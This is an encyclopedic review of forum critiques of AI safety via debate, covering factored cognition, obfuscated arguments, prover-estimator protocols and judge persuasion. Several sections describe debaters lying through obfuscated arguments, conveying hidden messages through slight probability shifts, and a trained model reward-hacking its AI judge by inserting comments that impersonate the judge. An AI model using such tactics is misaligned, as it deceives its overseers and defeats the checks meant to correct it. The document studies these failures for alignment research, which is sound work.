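# Critiques of AI Safety via Debate on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

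## How debate is meant to work, and why it depends on breaking questions into parts

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems to answer questions honestly when people cannot check the answers unaided. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judge decides who won, and the verdict determines the rewards used to train both systems. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. Much of the later criticism appeared on LessWrong, a public forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and on the Alignment Forum, a linked site for researchers who study how to make AI systems do what people want.

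Debate is meant to help people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to judge alone. On easy tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour for a system to imitate. On harder ones, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, a person cannot demonstrate the behaviour but can still recognise a good attempt. On tasks harder still, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. Irving and colleagues proposed that a second system should point out the flaw. The criticism may also be flawed, so the first system gets to reply, and the exchange continues.

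### The debate game

In the simplest version, two debaters see a question and each gives an answer (possibly the same one). They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, perhaps after being told to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so each debater benefits from exposing the other's errors. The model trains by self-play, arguing both sides and improving against copies of itself, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go. Because human time is limited, another model, trained to predict human verdicts, would judge most of the debates. After training, users can skip the debate and take the opening answer.

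OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a blog post that accompanied the paper of the same name, illustrates the game with a debate about the best place to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob counters that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind. The judge's certainty is a poor signal to stop, because a judge who had forgotten about passports would have felt certain of Bali after two statements.

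The debaters follow one line of argument rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. A debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice had answered "Bali" with "Wait, Hawaii", Bob should have won, since Bali was already enough to beat Alaska.

All of this depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that lying in this game is "harder" than refuting a lie. They offer no proof of this conjecture about judges and debaters, and write that whether it holds in a particular setting is "empirical". If it does hold, they hope that both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could at every Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. They also hope that ordinary training methods would find such an equilibrium and produce systems about as capable as those trained with no safety measures.

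"AI Safety via Debate" reported one machine experiment, which gave the claim some early support. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. The debaters saw the whole image, argued for different digits, and took turns revealing pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters. The liar had to name a false digit in advance; without that rule, accuracy fell to 74.4%. Debaters could not falsify pixels as they could statements in a verbal debate, so the experiment tested selective evidence more than outright lying.

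### Why a short debate might settle a very large question

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, such a judge can answer only the questions in the class P. If a single AI system supplies an answer together with evidence, the judge can settle questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A reply from an opponent adds another level. The judge now accepts a statement q when

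∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when Alice has some opening x that survives every reply y that Bob could make. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the levels add up to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. PSPACE includes questions whose full justification is a tree of exponentially many arguments.

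For example, suppose Alice states how many primes lie below 2⁴⁰, a range of about 1.1 trillion numbers, which is too many for a human judge to test. Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes a figure for the upper half. If the total is false, the figure for at least one half is false, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and Bob again picks a false part. After forty halvings a single number remains, and the judge can settle the dispute by checking that Alice's figures add up and testing whether that number is prime, without examining the rest of the range.

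The claim that debate can reach PSPACE is a theorem about this formal game, and its proof takes a few lines. The theorem does not establish the claim about lying to human beings, and Irving and colleagues call the complexity arguments "analogies only". Their model gives the debaters unlimited computing power and assumes a judge who is limited but never makes errors. Both idealisations matter in the example about primes, because Bob must know the true counts to point to the false half, and a judge who gets one addition wrong may declare the liar the winner. Changes to the rules can increase what debate can achieve in theory. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP, which contains PSPACE, but this greater theoretical power does not help a judge who makes mistakes.

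### Amplification, HCH and factored cognition

The prime example also works because each half can be counted independently and the two counts added to get the total. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that hard questions in general can be split like this, into subquestions small enough for a person to answer or check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares such splitting with the way a debate narrows to a claim that is easy to verify.

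The hypothesis entered the discussion through iterated amplification, an earlier, related method that Christiano developed. A human who cannot answer a question breaks it into subquestions. A model answers those, the human combines its answers into an answer to the original question, and the model then trains on that question and answer. In the next round, the improved model answers the subquestions, so the human and the model together can attempt harder questions. The idealised version is HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH", which is a tree of humans who each have a little time and can pass subquestions to further copies of themselves.

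Irving and colleagues found debate while trying to understand amplification, and they regard the two as roughly equivalent in theory, since PSPACE can be defined through either adversarial games or recursion. But they saw one advantage to debate. The debaters find the subquestions, so it can work even if finding good ones is beyond human ability.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this difference precise in a comment on Abram Demski's December 2020 post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, which looks for a defence of debate that does not need the hypothesis. Shah separated two versions of it:

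- **Strong version.** For any question, a human can either answer it correctly or break it into subquestions and combine the subanswers into the right answer.
- **Weak version.** For any question with a correct answer, there exists a tree of subquestions that supports the answer. A human can verify each leaf of the tree directly, and can verify each higher node on the assumption that the answers below it are correct. The human never approves a wrong answer when the subanswers are right.

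Amplification and any use of HCH as a standard for good answers need the strong version, because in both a human splits the question into parts. Debate needs only the weak version, but it assumes more about the AI systems, which must be powerful enough to find the whole tree.

Shah argues that the weak version suffices. The honest debater states an answer and the subanswers that support it. The opponent must either concede or dispute one of the subanswers, and each dispute moves the debate one level down the tree. In a finite tree, the disputes eventually reach a leaf, where the judge verifies the honest debater's statement. Demski noticed that this argument relies on a rule forcing the debaters to engage with each other's subclaims. Without one, a dishonest debater would much rather ignore the honest tree and build a rival one, perhaps an endless one. Shah suggested exploring both trees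 in parallel, which would double the work.

The two also disagreed about how much the weak version covers. Demski asked what Plato had for lunch two days before meeting Socrates. The true answer might be "fish", but no argument of any length could establish it. Shah replied that in that case we should want an AI system to answer that nobody can know from the information we have. This seems right, but it limits the hypothesis to answers that someone could justify, rather than all true answers.

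The length of debates is a more serious limit. Debates with a fixed number of turns can settle every question only if each question has a verifiable tree of limited depth, and Shah wrote that this version of the hypothesis is "presumably not true". Some questions will therefore need longer debates than are practical. Irving and colleagues expected this, and wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend that admission against an opponent who claims to know the answer.

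### Wentworth's objection

In August 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth attacked the whole family of proposals in a post he labelled a rant, warning readers that it set out raw intuitions and was harsher than his considered view would be. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and saw no reason to expect it to avoid the failures of finite ones. In his view, most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, but their organisations still perform badly because coordination and good interfaces between people's work are scarce. He compared debate to an extremely long jury trial and objected that juries are not known for their accuracy.

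Wentworth's main experimental evidence came from Ought, a research organisation that set out to test factored cognition. Between September and November 2018, Ought had people solve programming problems in relay. Each player worked for ten minutes (Wentworth remembered it as about five) and then passed code and notes to someone who had not seen the problem before. Ought's later write-up, *solving math problems by relay*, reports that the groups solved some of the problems but less efficiently than one person working alone. A participant told Wentworth, however, that players spent their turns catching up on the notes until somebody ignored the shared document and solved the whole problem alone.

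The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Ought's *progress update* (2018) explains that the relay software imposed a strict time limit but did not otherwise enforce decomposition, so players could choose not to factor the problem at all. The experimenter did not think there was "much to conclude" about factored cognition, since the problems, the teams or the software might each have been to blame. One player recalled ten-page documents that took a full turn to read, but made good progress whenever the notes set out a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for primes. Before anyone played, Shah predicted that ten-minute turns would make one problem nearly impossible, but that a 45-minute problem would be much more feasible. In hindsight, Shah would have been more optimistic about thirty-minute turns, even on somewhat harder problems.

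Wentworth also drew evidence from everyday business. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, but together they usually write a worse contract than an owner who also knows the law. Wentworth noted that companies have had strong incentives to solve this problem for centuries. A commenter with experience of hardware projects gave a more specific example. Ten engineers could design a better device than one, but only by constantly explaining things to each other, because a problem with a laser might call for a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip might show that the team had misread what users wanted. The commenter said that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have produced nothing.

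In the best replies, commenters deny that human organisations are a fair comparison. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to both forums, pointed out that economists explain the inefficiency of firms and markets by the conflicting interests of the people in them. Copies of one person have no such conflict, and HCH has an unlimited supply of free labour, so Wei Dai asked why that would not be enough. Wentworth answered that start-ups of about twenty people, most of whom shared the same goals, still had plenty of trouble coordinating. HCH might also have a problem of its own, because the messages that travel furthest up a very large tree would be the catchiest ones, whether or not they were correct.

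Shah argued that a bureaucracy built from one model could work out an elaborate protocol once and reuse it everywhere, whereas a human organisation must train every employee. Wentworth agreed, but said this should then be more central to the proposals and that testing it on people should be a high priority. Some of Ought's work roughly did such testing. Shah also appealed to scale, since a hundred rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ agents. This was less persuasive because, as Wentworth said, bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

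On balance, the objection seriously weakens the strong version. Wei Dai and Shah give reasons why copies of a model might coordinate better than employees do, but neither points to a case where people have split hard intellectual problems in the way amplification requires.

Most of the evidence does not undermine the weak version. The relay players had to find a decomposition, or work within someone else's, without time to understand the problem, whereas a debater sees the whole problem and hands nothing over to a stranger. The judge does work from a partial view, but only has to check a step that someone else has found, which may be far easier. In a separate exchange with Wentworth, one commenter gave the example of software, where it is very hard to tell whether a program has a security hole but usually easy to confirm a correct report of one. Wentworth replied that people would rarely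 notice the cases where confirming is hard, even if such cases were common. The comparison with juries also casts doubt on the judge's ability to check, though it is more about whether judges can resist persuasion than whether questions can be broken into parts.

The doubt about whether a suitable tree exists does carry over. If the choice of laser depends on the algorithm and the algorithm depends on what users need, a judge who sees one node and its subanswers may lack the fact that matters. Irving and colleagues describe a case of this kind, in which Alice reports the outcome of a simulation that involves chance. She can pick the random noise so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. A judge who checks any one step will find nothing wrong and will approve a misleading result. Irving and colleagues raise a similar doubt about questions that depend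 on many pieces of evidence, where focusing on one piece works well if the pieces simply add up but may not work otherwise.

Wentworth also argued in the comments that a strategy that relies on factoring everything would fail if there were even one subproblem that nobody could factor. How serious this is for debate depends on what happens when the debaters reach such a subproblem. If they can say that the question is beyond them, and defend saying so, the gap makes debate less useful but not unsafe. If a dishonest debater can win there, it is much worse. In debate, the human no longer has to search for the tree, but the honest debater has to find the false node in an opponent's tree. An obfuscated argument, which is a long case for a false conclusion with a flaw that neither side can locate, may make that impossible. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the honest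 side in such a debate can do no better than guess at random, as if Bob knew that Alice's count of the primes was wrong but had no idea which half to challenge.

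## Whether the honest debater wins

Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would be honest at every equilibrium of the debate game. For that to happen, an honest equilibrium must exist, there must be no dishonest ones, and debaters with limited computing power must be able to reach an honest one. Critics on the forums have questioned all three conditions. Their objections start with the judge, whose verdicts determine which strategies win.

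### What the judge should believe

In July 2020, Abram Demski asked what rule a judge should follow when the full evidence is too long to check. Demski imagined a judge who can add only two numbers, and debaters who argue about the sum of a longer list. An honest debater would keep halving the disputed part of the list, as in the example about primes, until only two numbers were left for the judge to add.

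Demski argued that a judge who favours the answer that seems more likely to be true, given what the debaters have shown, does not reliably punish lies. Early in training both debaters say many false things, so if Bob catches Alice in a lie, the judge learns little about whether Bob's total is right. Late in training the judge has learned that the debater who answers first is usually correct. If Alice answers first, she can state a total and refuse to break it down, since subtotals would only give Bob more to attack, and win because the judge expects the first answer to be correct.

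A judge could instead accept any statement that nobody refutes, as in school debating. But this rule rewards whoever speaks last, because the other debater has no chance to refute the final statement.

Paul Christiano replied with a rule that depends on the number of rounds remaining. When none remain, the judge makes a best guess and gives little credit to claims that are not self-evident. When N + 1 rounds remain and nobody objects, the judge assumes that the debaters could have defended each statement in a debate of N rounds. If someone objects, the debaters spend the remaining rounds on the disputed statement, and under the rules OpenAI used at the end of 2019, that dispute alone decided the winner. The judge therefore accepts an unchallenged subtotal for four numbers if there are still rounds left to split it, but treats it as a bare assertion if there are none.

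This deals with the problem of the last word, but the judge still depends on how well the debaters catch each other's lies. Christiano accepted that they will not catch them reliably at the start of training, and called the question of what a judge can infer from N rounds "basically the open research question". Demski also worried about circular arguments too long for the debate to expose. Christiano answered that such an argument ends in claims the judge doubts, so the judge will doubt the conclusion too. That seems right, but the judge would also doubt a true answer that needed a very long argument to support it.

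Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey had already found that a debate's length affects its accuracy. In the simple model of *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, debaters reveal true features of the world to a judge who updates correctly on each one. The judge reaches the correct answer if the debate has at least as many rounds as there are features relevant to the question, but shorter debates can produce large errors.

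### Demski's scoring game

In December 2020, Demski tried changing the scores instead. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that would show a human why it is bad. In its game, the judge assesses each statement as it is made. A debater who convincingly refutes the previous argument gains 1 point, and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes scores 0.

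In Demski's example, a person asks how to spend $100. One AI system suggests a kitten. A second system objects that the person may soon move to a flat that bans pets, and suggests doughnuts for colleagues instead. The judge agrees, so the first system scores −2 and the second +1. The first system replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. The judge agrees again, the points shift in the first system's favour, and the second system concedes.

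The penalty has to exceed the reward because the debate may stop after any turn. Suppose it has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, and a losing debater has only a dishonest reply left, which the opponent is sure to refute if the debate continues. With a penalty of 1, the debater gains 1 point and loses 0.9 on average, so lying is better than conceding. With a penalty of 2, the average loss rises to 1.8, so conceding is better.

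The expected score of an attack is therefore its chance of success minus twice the chance that the opponent refutes it, so an attack is worth making only if success is more than twice as likely as refutation. Whether this favours honesty depends on the judge. The table gives illustrative numbers for two judges.

| Judge | Attack | Chance of success | Chance of refutation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
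| Discerning | Honest attack on a lie | 80% | 20% | +0.4 |
| Discerning | False attack on a truth | 50% | 40% | −0.3 |
| Easily misled | Honest attack on a lie | 40% | 30% | −0.2 |
| Easily misled | False attack on a truth | 70% | 20% | +0.3 |

Debaters do best to attack lies and concede to the truth when the judge is discerning, but to attack the truth and leave lies alone when the judge is easily misled. Demski thought that a fairly reliable judge would give debaters more reason to be honest than to lie, but noted that some lies are much easier to defend than others, so lying might still be the better strategy on some questions.

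Demski also admitted that honesty might not be the only equilibrium. If every argument has some reply that would fool the judge, a debater may concede to a lie for fear of the reply to an honest objection. Rohin Shah argued in the comments that if even honest arguments always have convincing rebuttals, nothing in the game distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones, so no scoring rule can make honesty the unique equilibrium. If arguments run out before the debate ends, he argued, the honest debater makes the statement that nobody can answer, and ordinary zero-sum scoring is enough. Demski then added a note to the post conceding that it gave little reason to prefer the new scores.

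Demski still had a weaker hope that, even if convincing dishonest replies always exist, they might be harder to find in training than honest ones. Even then, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that an honest debater could pursue other aims by choosing among the many arguments that can win a debate with the correct verdict.

### Obfuscated arguments

Demski's remaining hope requires honest refutations to be easy to find. In *Debate update*, also from December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that such refutations were often not easy to find in debates between people. The debaters argued about physics problems involving icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Judges had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected careful readers who could not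 solve the problems alone.

The researchers changed the rules each time dishonest debaters found a loophole. When debaters dodged questions, the researchers made both sides state explicit claims and pursue one of them. When debaters exploited ambiguous wording, the researchers let the opponent question a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. When debaters stalled by returning to the same question, the researchers deducted points for choosing where the debate went next.

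One tactic, the obfuscated argument, still worked after all these changes. Both debaters know that the argument's conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which few of its steps are flawed, and the argument is too large to search for them. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being false.

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks an unrelated statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

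1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, claim 2 is false, because F is false. If A is false, claim 1 is false, and claim 2 is true because logic counts a conditional with a false first part as true.

Alice can defend claim 1 in the same way. She picks another even-odds statement B and claims "B implies A", and then "if B implies A, then A". If A is true, both claims are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. The same method splits claim 2. Each round doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false one. Even a judge who checked a hundred different claims would miss it about nine times in ten.

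Distrusting all such arguments would mean rejecting some true answers, because a true answer can also need a long argument in which every step matters. A dishonest opponent can then claim it contains a mistake. In both cases, the judge sees one debater present a long argument and the other allege a flaw without locating it. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument will be correct, but so will almost every step in an obfuscated one. Two honest arguments from the physics debates had about thirty steps even with less than half of each written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a step.

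The honest debater could try to persuade the judge that the opponent's argument is of this kind, which may work when the trick is familiar. For example, a liar might claim that a huge number has no prime factors below some point and none above it. Both debaters can show by a test that the number is not prime, but neither can find a factor. The honest debater can at least explain that factoring is notoriously hard, so the failure to find a factor proves little. But in physics, an expert may distrust an argument only because, after years of solving problems, they feel that the approach is messy, and a lay judge cannot check that feeling.

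It is unclear how common the problem is. The researchers could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. It was also less clear how much the tactic mattered in free-form debates, where dishonest debaters had many other ways to cause confusion.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial computation, rather than the unlimited computation that the PSPACE result assumes, the judge can trust only answers in MA. MA is a class much like NP, in which a checker who may use randomness verifies a written proof of manageable length. The debaters could then simply write out the whole proof and let a model trained to imitate a human check every step, which the back-and-forth of debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

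Similarly, in iterated amplification, a model may split a question into subquestions that it cannot answer, and nobody can tell the resulting tree of subquestions from a sound one without expanding the whole tree.

A June 2024 post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, describes a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments by giving up recursion. One debater writes out every step of the reasoning in a form that people can judge, and the other picks one step for a human to check. Under these rules, lying is harder than refuting a lie, because the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem being debated, however much the liar uses. But the written argument might be as long as a language model's entire training data. If the debaters shorten it by using steps that only an AI system can judge, and expand only the disputed ones, obfuscated arguments become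 possible again.

### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a way to keep the recursion. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, does not have to find the false one and only gives probabilities for them. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim down in turn, Bob gives new probabilities, and so on until a human judges a claim directly. In each round Alice's reward is

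w × a × (m − p),

where p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim and m is the answer implied by his estimates for its parts (or, in the last round, the human's verdict). The factor a is +1 if Alice said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high". The weight w grows from round to round. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's.

Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one, says that 90% is too low, and the human judges the subclaim. She gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gains nothing, because she cannot locate the flaw any better than Bob can.

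But Bob can use the same answer against a true argument. If Alice's conclusion needs all ten subclaims, Bob can say that exactly one is false and that he does not know which. Each subclaim again gets 90%, which is nearly right, but the conclusion gets 0%. The protocol therefore needs to assume stability, which limits how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. Errors would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to change the majority, so ρ is 4. For the argument that needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10.

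Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable way to break down the question, honesty guarantees her a minimum average reward whatever Bob does. If she lies, Bob has a strategy that limits her reward, even when her argument is unstable and obfuscated. Together these imply that Alice answers nearly all questions correctly at a Stackelberg equilibrium, where she commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best response. The result holds on average over many questions, so it does not guarantee the right verdict in every debate. The preprint's original main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 revision corrects.

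Bob's strategy needs computation comparable to Alice's only when each round has few subclaims. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

Beth Barnes commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the forum announcement by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes also found the paper's title a bit misleading. Jacob Pfau, who works on debate at the UK AI Security Institute, asked whether Barnes had already assumed that the problem affects only completeness, meaning debate's ability to accept true answers, and Barnes said yes. A judge can avoid false conclusions by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The 2020 problem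 was how to do that without rejecting honest arguments that look the same. Barnes did not think the new protocol solved the original examples.

Barnes is right about those examples, since the protocol is designed to reject true arguments that are too delicate. How much this matters depends on how often true answers have stable support. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better if they had used more independent lines of evidence. The announcement includes a proof that enough independent evidence makes a stable argument possible, but it raises the question of whether a human judge could tell that the evidence is independent. Stability clearly fails for a mathematical proof in which every step must hold, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check such proofs instead.

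### Training and the limits of any protocol

The guarantee against lying ensures that a good strategy for Bob exists, but training may not find it. The proof constructs the strategy with an algorithm that nobody could run, because each step needs the true answers. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested the protocol by training language models with reinforcement learning on long-text reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They matched the rewards to the theory, but the models consistently failed to learn truthful reasoning. Some exploited the estimator's weaknesses, and others settled into uninformative equilibria.

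This is direct evidence that an honest equilibrium that exists in theory can fail to emerge in practice, though failures in one set of tasks do not show that better training would also fail. A different debate set-up did better in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), but it needed word limits and careful balancing between the debaters.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced Bob's probabilities with a simpler procedure. Alice breaks her claim into parts and states an answer for each. Bob then either wins by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, or picks a part at random to examine further. For example, Alice might claim that most of 99 papers support a conclusion. If she counts 50 in support, a single mistake would overturn the majority, so Bob objects and wins. If she counts two-thirds in support and the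 majority claim is false, she must have miscounted at least a quarter of those papers, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a miscounted one without knowing which they are.

Honesty is now the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers every individual question. Bob no longer has to adapt to Alice's particular way of lying, which should make training easier. He may still miss the lie in a single debate. With ρ = 4 and five levels, he has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching it, so the debate has to run several thousand times before he is very likely to do so. Checking every final claim would take far more work, since splitting each claim into 99 subclaims over five levels produces about 9.5 billion of them.

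Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only source of information about human judgement is the verdicts it requests. This bears on Barnes's objection. In the formal-logic recipe, each claim depends on both of its parts being true, so ρ is 2, and ten levels again give 1,024. The new protocol finds the flaw no faster than random checking, and within this model no other protocol could be substantially faster. To accept long, delicate arguments that are true, debate would need another source of information about where a flaw is likely to be. Barnes had suggested one in the 2025 comments, a protocol that could test whether the debaters understand an argument well enough to know which part would contain the mistake.

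## Whether judges reward truth or persuasion

The guarantees for prover-estimator debate assume that the human judges the final claim correctly. Critics on the forums doubt that people would keep judging correctly once powerful systems were being trained to win their verdicts. If some false arguments persuade the judge better than true ones, systems may find those arguments during training and be rewarded for using them.

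### Searching for arguments that people accept

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, described a thought experiment in a comment on Richard Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021). He imagined an AI system trained to write sentences that a person would rate highly, on a scale from 1 to 100, for how good and useful they seem. He set aside the ways it might cheat, such as seizing control of the rating button, and supposed that it only ever wanted a high rating for its next sentence.

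Yudkowsky argued that this would still go wrong, because people's ability to recognise good arguments is "only rated to withstand up to a certain intensity of search". Ngo had traced human reasoning to a contest between speakers trying to persuade and listeners trying to tell good arguments from bad. Yudkowsky thought such a contest would make listeners about as resistant to bad arguments as they needed to be against other humans. But the system is useful only if its sentences get higher ratings than a human's would, which means it searches harder than humans do.

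The statistical part of the argument treats the rating U as the true value V plus an error D. Picking the sentence with the highest rating favours a high true value, but it also favours a large error. If V and D are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, a sentence with rating u has an average true value of

u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(D)).

When true value and error both have a variance of 1, a sentence rated 3 has an average true value of 1.5, and the rest of its rating is error. When the variance of the error is 10 instead, a sentence rated 11 has an average true value of only 1. Finding that sentence also takes a much longer search, because about 1 in 2,200 sentences is rated 11 or more in the second case, while about 1 in 59 is rated 3 or more in the first.

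This example shows that the best-looking sentences are worse than they look, but it doesn't show that searching harder does harm. With the larger error, a sentence rated 22 would have an average true value of 2, so more searching would still help a little. Yudkowsky's conclusion that a strong enough search will "break" the judge also requires that errors be much larger for some kinds of sentence than for others, and that a wide search will find those kinds. He compared this to an early search engine that ranked pages by how often they contained the word "omelet". The ranking found recipes until spammers filled their sales pages with the word. Hardly any ordinary page had looked like that, so the ranking's earlier success was a poor guide to how well it would work on spam.

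### What an opponent changes

Yudkowsky's argument is about one system and one person. In a debate, a false statement must still persuade the judge after the opponent's strongest reply. This should remove many errors that a person would recognise once someone pointed them out. But the opponent is also trained to win the same judge's approval, so it will search just as hard for replies that make a true statement look false.

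An opponent therefore helps only if warning the judge about a trick works better than using one. This requires more than the original conjecture about lying, because a persuasive trick may contain no false statement to refute.

Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky's argument and saw it as a reason to value debate, which might help people reliably evaluate more complex arguments. Ngo expected debate to fail eventually but hoped it would work long enough to help people find a more scalable way of aligning AI, though Ngo had no strong view on whether this hope was justified. A commenter called Ofer raised a difficulty for any plan that relies on limited optimisation. Getting a system to perform at about human level while staying aligned may be a much narrower target than getting it to earn the highest possible rating.

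William Saunders suggested limiting what the judge sees. If the system could write only single steps of a mathematical proof, and the judge rated each step without seeing the earlier ones, Saunders would not expect the system to exploit the judge. Harder theorems need more steps, but not necessarily harder steps.

For other subjects, this defence depends on factored cognition, and Saunders said it was hard to know whether arguments in general could be split up this way. The defence would also miss tricks like the random noise in Alice's simulation.

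### True statements that steer the judge

Joe Collman argued in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* (2021) that a debate might also fail to answer the question when the judge believes only true things. Collman reasoned that a judge who cares about consequences is choosing the verdict that would do the most good, whatever the instructions say.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers "4". Bob ignores the question, describes a practical way to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and argues convincingly that rewarding such answers would be best for the world. The judge may well choose Bob. Bob could also include "4", but if answers have a length limit, even that would leave less room for something more valuable.

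Collman was at least 99% confident that this would happen with optimal play and a judge of this kind, but only 70% confident that it had no trivial fix and was unsafe to ignore. If debaters stop answering the question, developers can no longer steer training by choosing what to ask. Debaters can also pick whichever topic best exploits the judge's biases, such as a preference for radical plans to save the world.

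One commenter objected that the judge can read both answers, and so can use Bob's plan while still naming "4" as the correct answer. Collman had already argued that the verdict also trains the debaters, so choosing Bob encourages future debaters to volunteer valuable information. The commenter replied that if this is good for the world, there is no problem, and if it is bad, a sensible judge would refuse to choose Bob unless Bob had manipulated them.

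Collman accepted that the harm comes from manipulation, but said that good and bad cases of ignoring the question would be hard to tell apart. If judges are sometimes right to reward a system for ignoring the question, doing so is no longer strong evidence that something has gone wrong. Collman compared the judge to someone in a burning building choosing between "There's a fire!" and "One o'clock would be best" as answers to a question about lunch. Few people would choose the answer about lunch, and we would not want to rely on the values of someone who did.

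Collman's reply is convincing about detecting manipulation, but there is a partial remedy. Collman thought restricting debaters to yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers would remove the problem in practice, though it would make debate less useful for open questions.

Holland and colleagues describe a subtler way to steer a judge. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, a debater can show that it is by choosing evidence that also suggests the owners neglected its maintenance, which nobody asked about. In the mathematical model, the debater reports a probability in each round, and the opponent objects if it is too far from their own estimate. The debater shifts every report slightly up to convey one hidden message, or slightly down to convey the opposite.

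No single shift is large enough to make a debater lose, but together the shifts can reveal the message. The amount of information guaranteed to be revealed grows with the number of rounds and with the square of the shift, so a shift half as large needs four times as many rounds to reveal the same amount. Letting the opponent challenge the average of the last 100 reports would expose persistent shifts about a tenth the size of those detectable from one report, but it would give the judge more work. The model measures how much a transcript reveals, and people may not notice or act on all of it.

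### Training debaters against AI judges

Judge hacking means winning reward in a debate by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of by being right. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* is the largest test of whether debate prevents this. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class trained on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. One debater, Alice, wrote a solution, and the other, Bob, criticised it. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. In a comparison run, the judge read Alice's solution without any criticism from Bob.

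Without a critic, the result was close to what Yudkowsky had predicted. Alice's reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 60% of the way through training, almost all her solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob present, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him, and stayed near its peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points because, on tasks with no answer key, developers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so they would not know when to stop training.

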